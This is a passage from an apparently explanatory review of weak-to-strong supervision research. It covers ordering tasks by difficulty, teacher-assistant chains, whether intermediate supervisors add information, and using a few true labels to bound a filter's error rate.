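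Such a chain also needs the tasks in order of difficulty, and few tasks have difficulty ratings like those of chess puzzles. Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier, but it tended to rate longer questions as harder even when small models found them easy. They also rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it reliably, which requires the true answers. Sorting by confidence is another option, but it worked poorly on rotated digits.

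Choosing easy tasks does not always help on its own. The filter used in the chess chain tends to keep easy puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose puzzles of the same difficulty without checking the labels, the 4B student's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.7%, but the 14B student's fell from 38.1% to 35.9%.

### Is there a distance between supervisors?

Optimal transport can place a domain halfway between two others because the distance between distributions can be measured. Neither size nor accuracy, the obvious candidates, is enough to measure the distance between supervisors, because the maths results depend on both and supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different effects.

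Burns and colleagues compared students trained on two sets of weak labels of equal accuracy. In one set, the errors came from a simpler classifier that the student could copy exactly, and the student was hardly more accurate than its labels. In the other, the errors were random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels because the errors had no pattern to learn.

The share of questions on which two supervisors disagree is a true distance, but it does not help build a path between them. If a weak supervisor gets six of ten questions right, the shortest path to a perfect supervisor corrects the four wrong answers one at a time, and building that path requires knowing which four are wrong.

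There is also a difference in what the steps are supposed to achieve. With a true distance, going through an intermediate point can never be shorter than going directly. The argument for teacher assistants assumes the opposite. Writing $\varepsilon(A, B)$ for the error left when $B$ learns from $A$, *BRIDGE* (2025) assumes that

$$\varepsilon(\text{teacher}, \text{assistant}) + \varepsilon(\text{assistant}, \text{student}) < \varepsilon(\text{teacher}, \text{student})$$

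Two small steps could be easier in total than one large step if difficulty grows faster than the gap. If it grew with the square of the gap, one step of 4 would have a difficulty of 16, and two steps of 2 would have a total difficulty of 8. But *BRIDGE* acknowledges that this inequality is an assumption. Its evidence is that an assistant trained on 10% of the teacher's explanations beats a small student trained on all the true labels. This result compares two different models, so it does not test whether the student learns better through the assistant.

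### Is there anything to interpolate towards?

Methods such as GOAT need samples from both the source and target domains. These experiments have plenty of unlabelled tasks, including hard ones, but lack a better supervisor to serve as the target. *TAID* and *MiCoTA* can create intermediate supervisors because they start with a strong teacher. In a weak-to-strong chain, the only substitute for that teacher is the student's own judgement, so mixing it with the weak labels is the nearest equivalent to interpolation.

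Hard tasks may be available, but they cannot be averaged with easy ones as images can. The average of two chess positions is usually not a legal position, so tasks of medium difficulty have to be found or written. For work that nobody can judge, it would also be hard to tell which tasks are of medium difficulty.

### Does an intermediate supervisor add correct information?

Domains generated only from source and target add no evidence about the target labels. Intermediate models, by contrast, have knowledge from pretraining that the weak supervisor lacks, but the strong student usually has much of it already. In the maths chain, the clearest test of this, the better intermediate model passed on nothing extra that could be measured. The methods with the largest gains used either the student's own knowledge, as in mixing answers, or additional true labels, as in the chess filter.

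Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for human supervisors. During pretraining, their strong models had probably seen people solve many similar tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The image experiment with a PGR of 42% partly eases this concern, since that student had never seen class labels before. The strong models were also surprisingly bad at copying weak models' mistakes, and the largest copied them least. A model trained on a lot of human writing might copy human mistakes much more easily.

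### Can anyone check the supervisor without true labels?

A student's agreement with its supervisor is an unreliable guide to its accuracy. In the maths experiments, whenever a student's accuracy fell late in training, its score from the teacher kept rising. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student best matched held-out weak labels. Using true labels to decide when to stop would have raised PGR by about 10 points.

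A small number of true labels can give a real guarantee. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use them to decide how strict their filter should be. If $n$ labelled examples pass the filter and a share $\hat{r}$ of their weak labels is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate is at most

$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For example, if 3% of the checked labels are wrong, 306 examples are enough to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%. This guarantee holds for a filter setting chosen in advance, and trying many settings weakens it. The examples also have to come from the tasks that need labels. A filter trained on one kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions, became unreliable on another, such as chess.

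In the test with a limit of 10%, the filter kept only 16% of the weak labels. Since it tends to keep easy examples, the discarded 84% probably included most of the hard tasks, the ones that needed a better supervisor.
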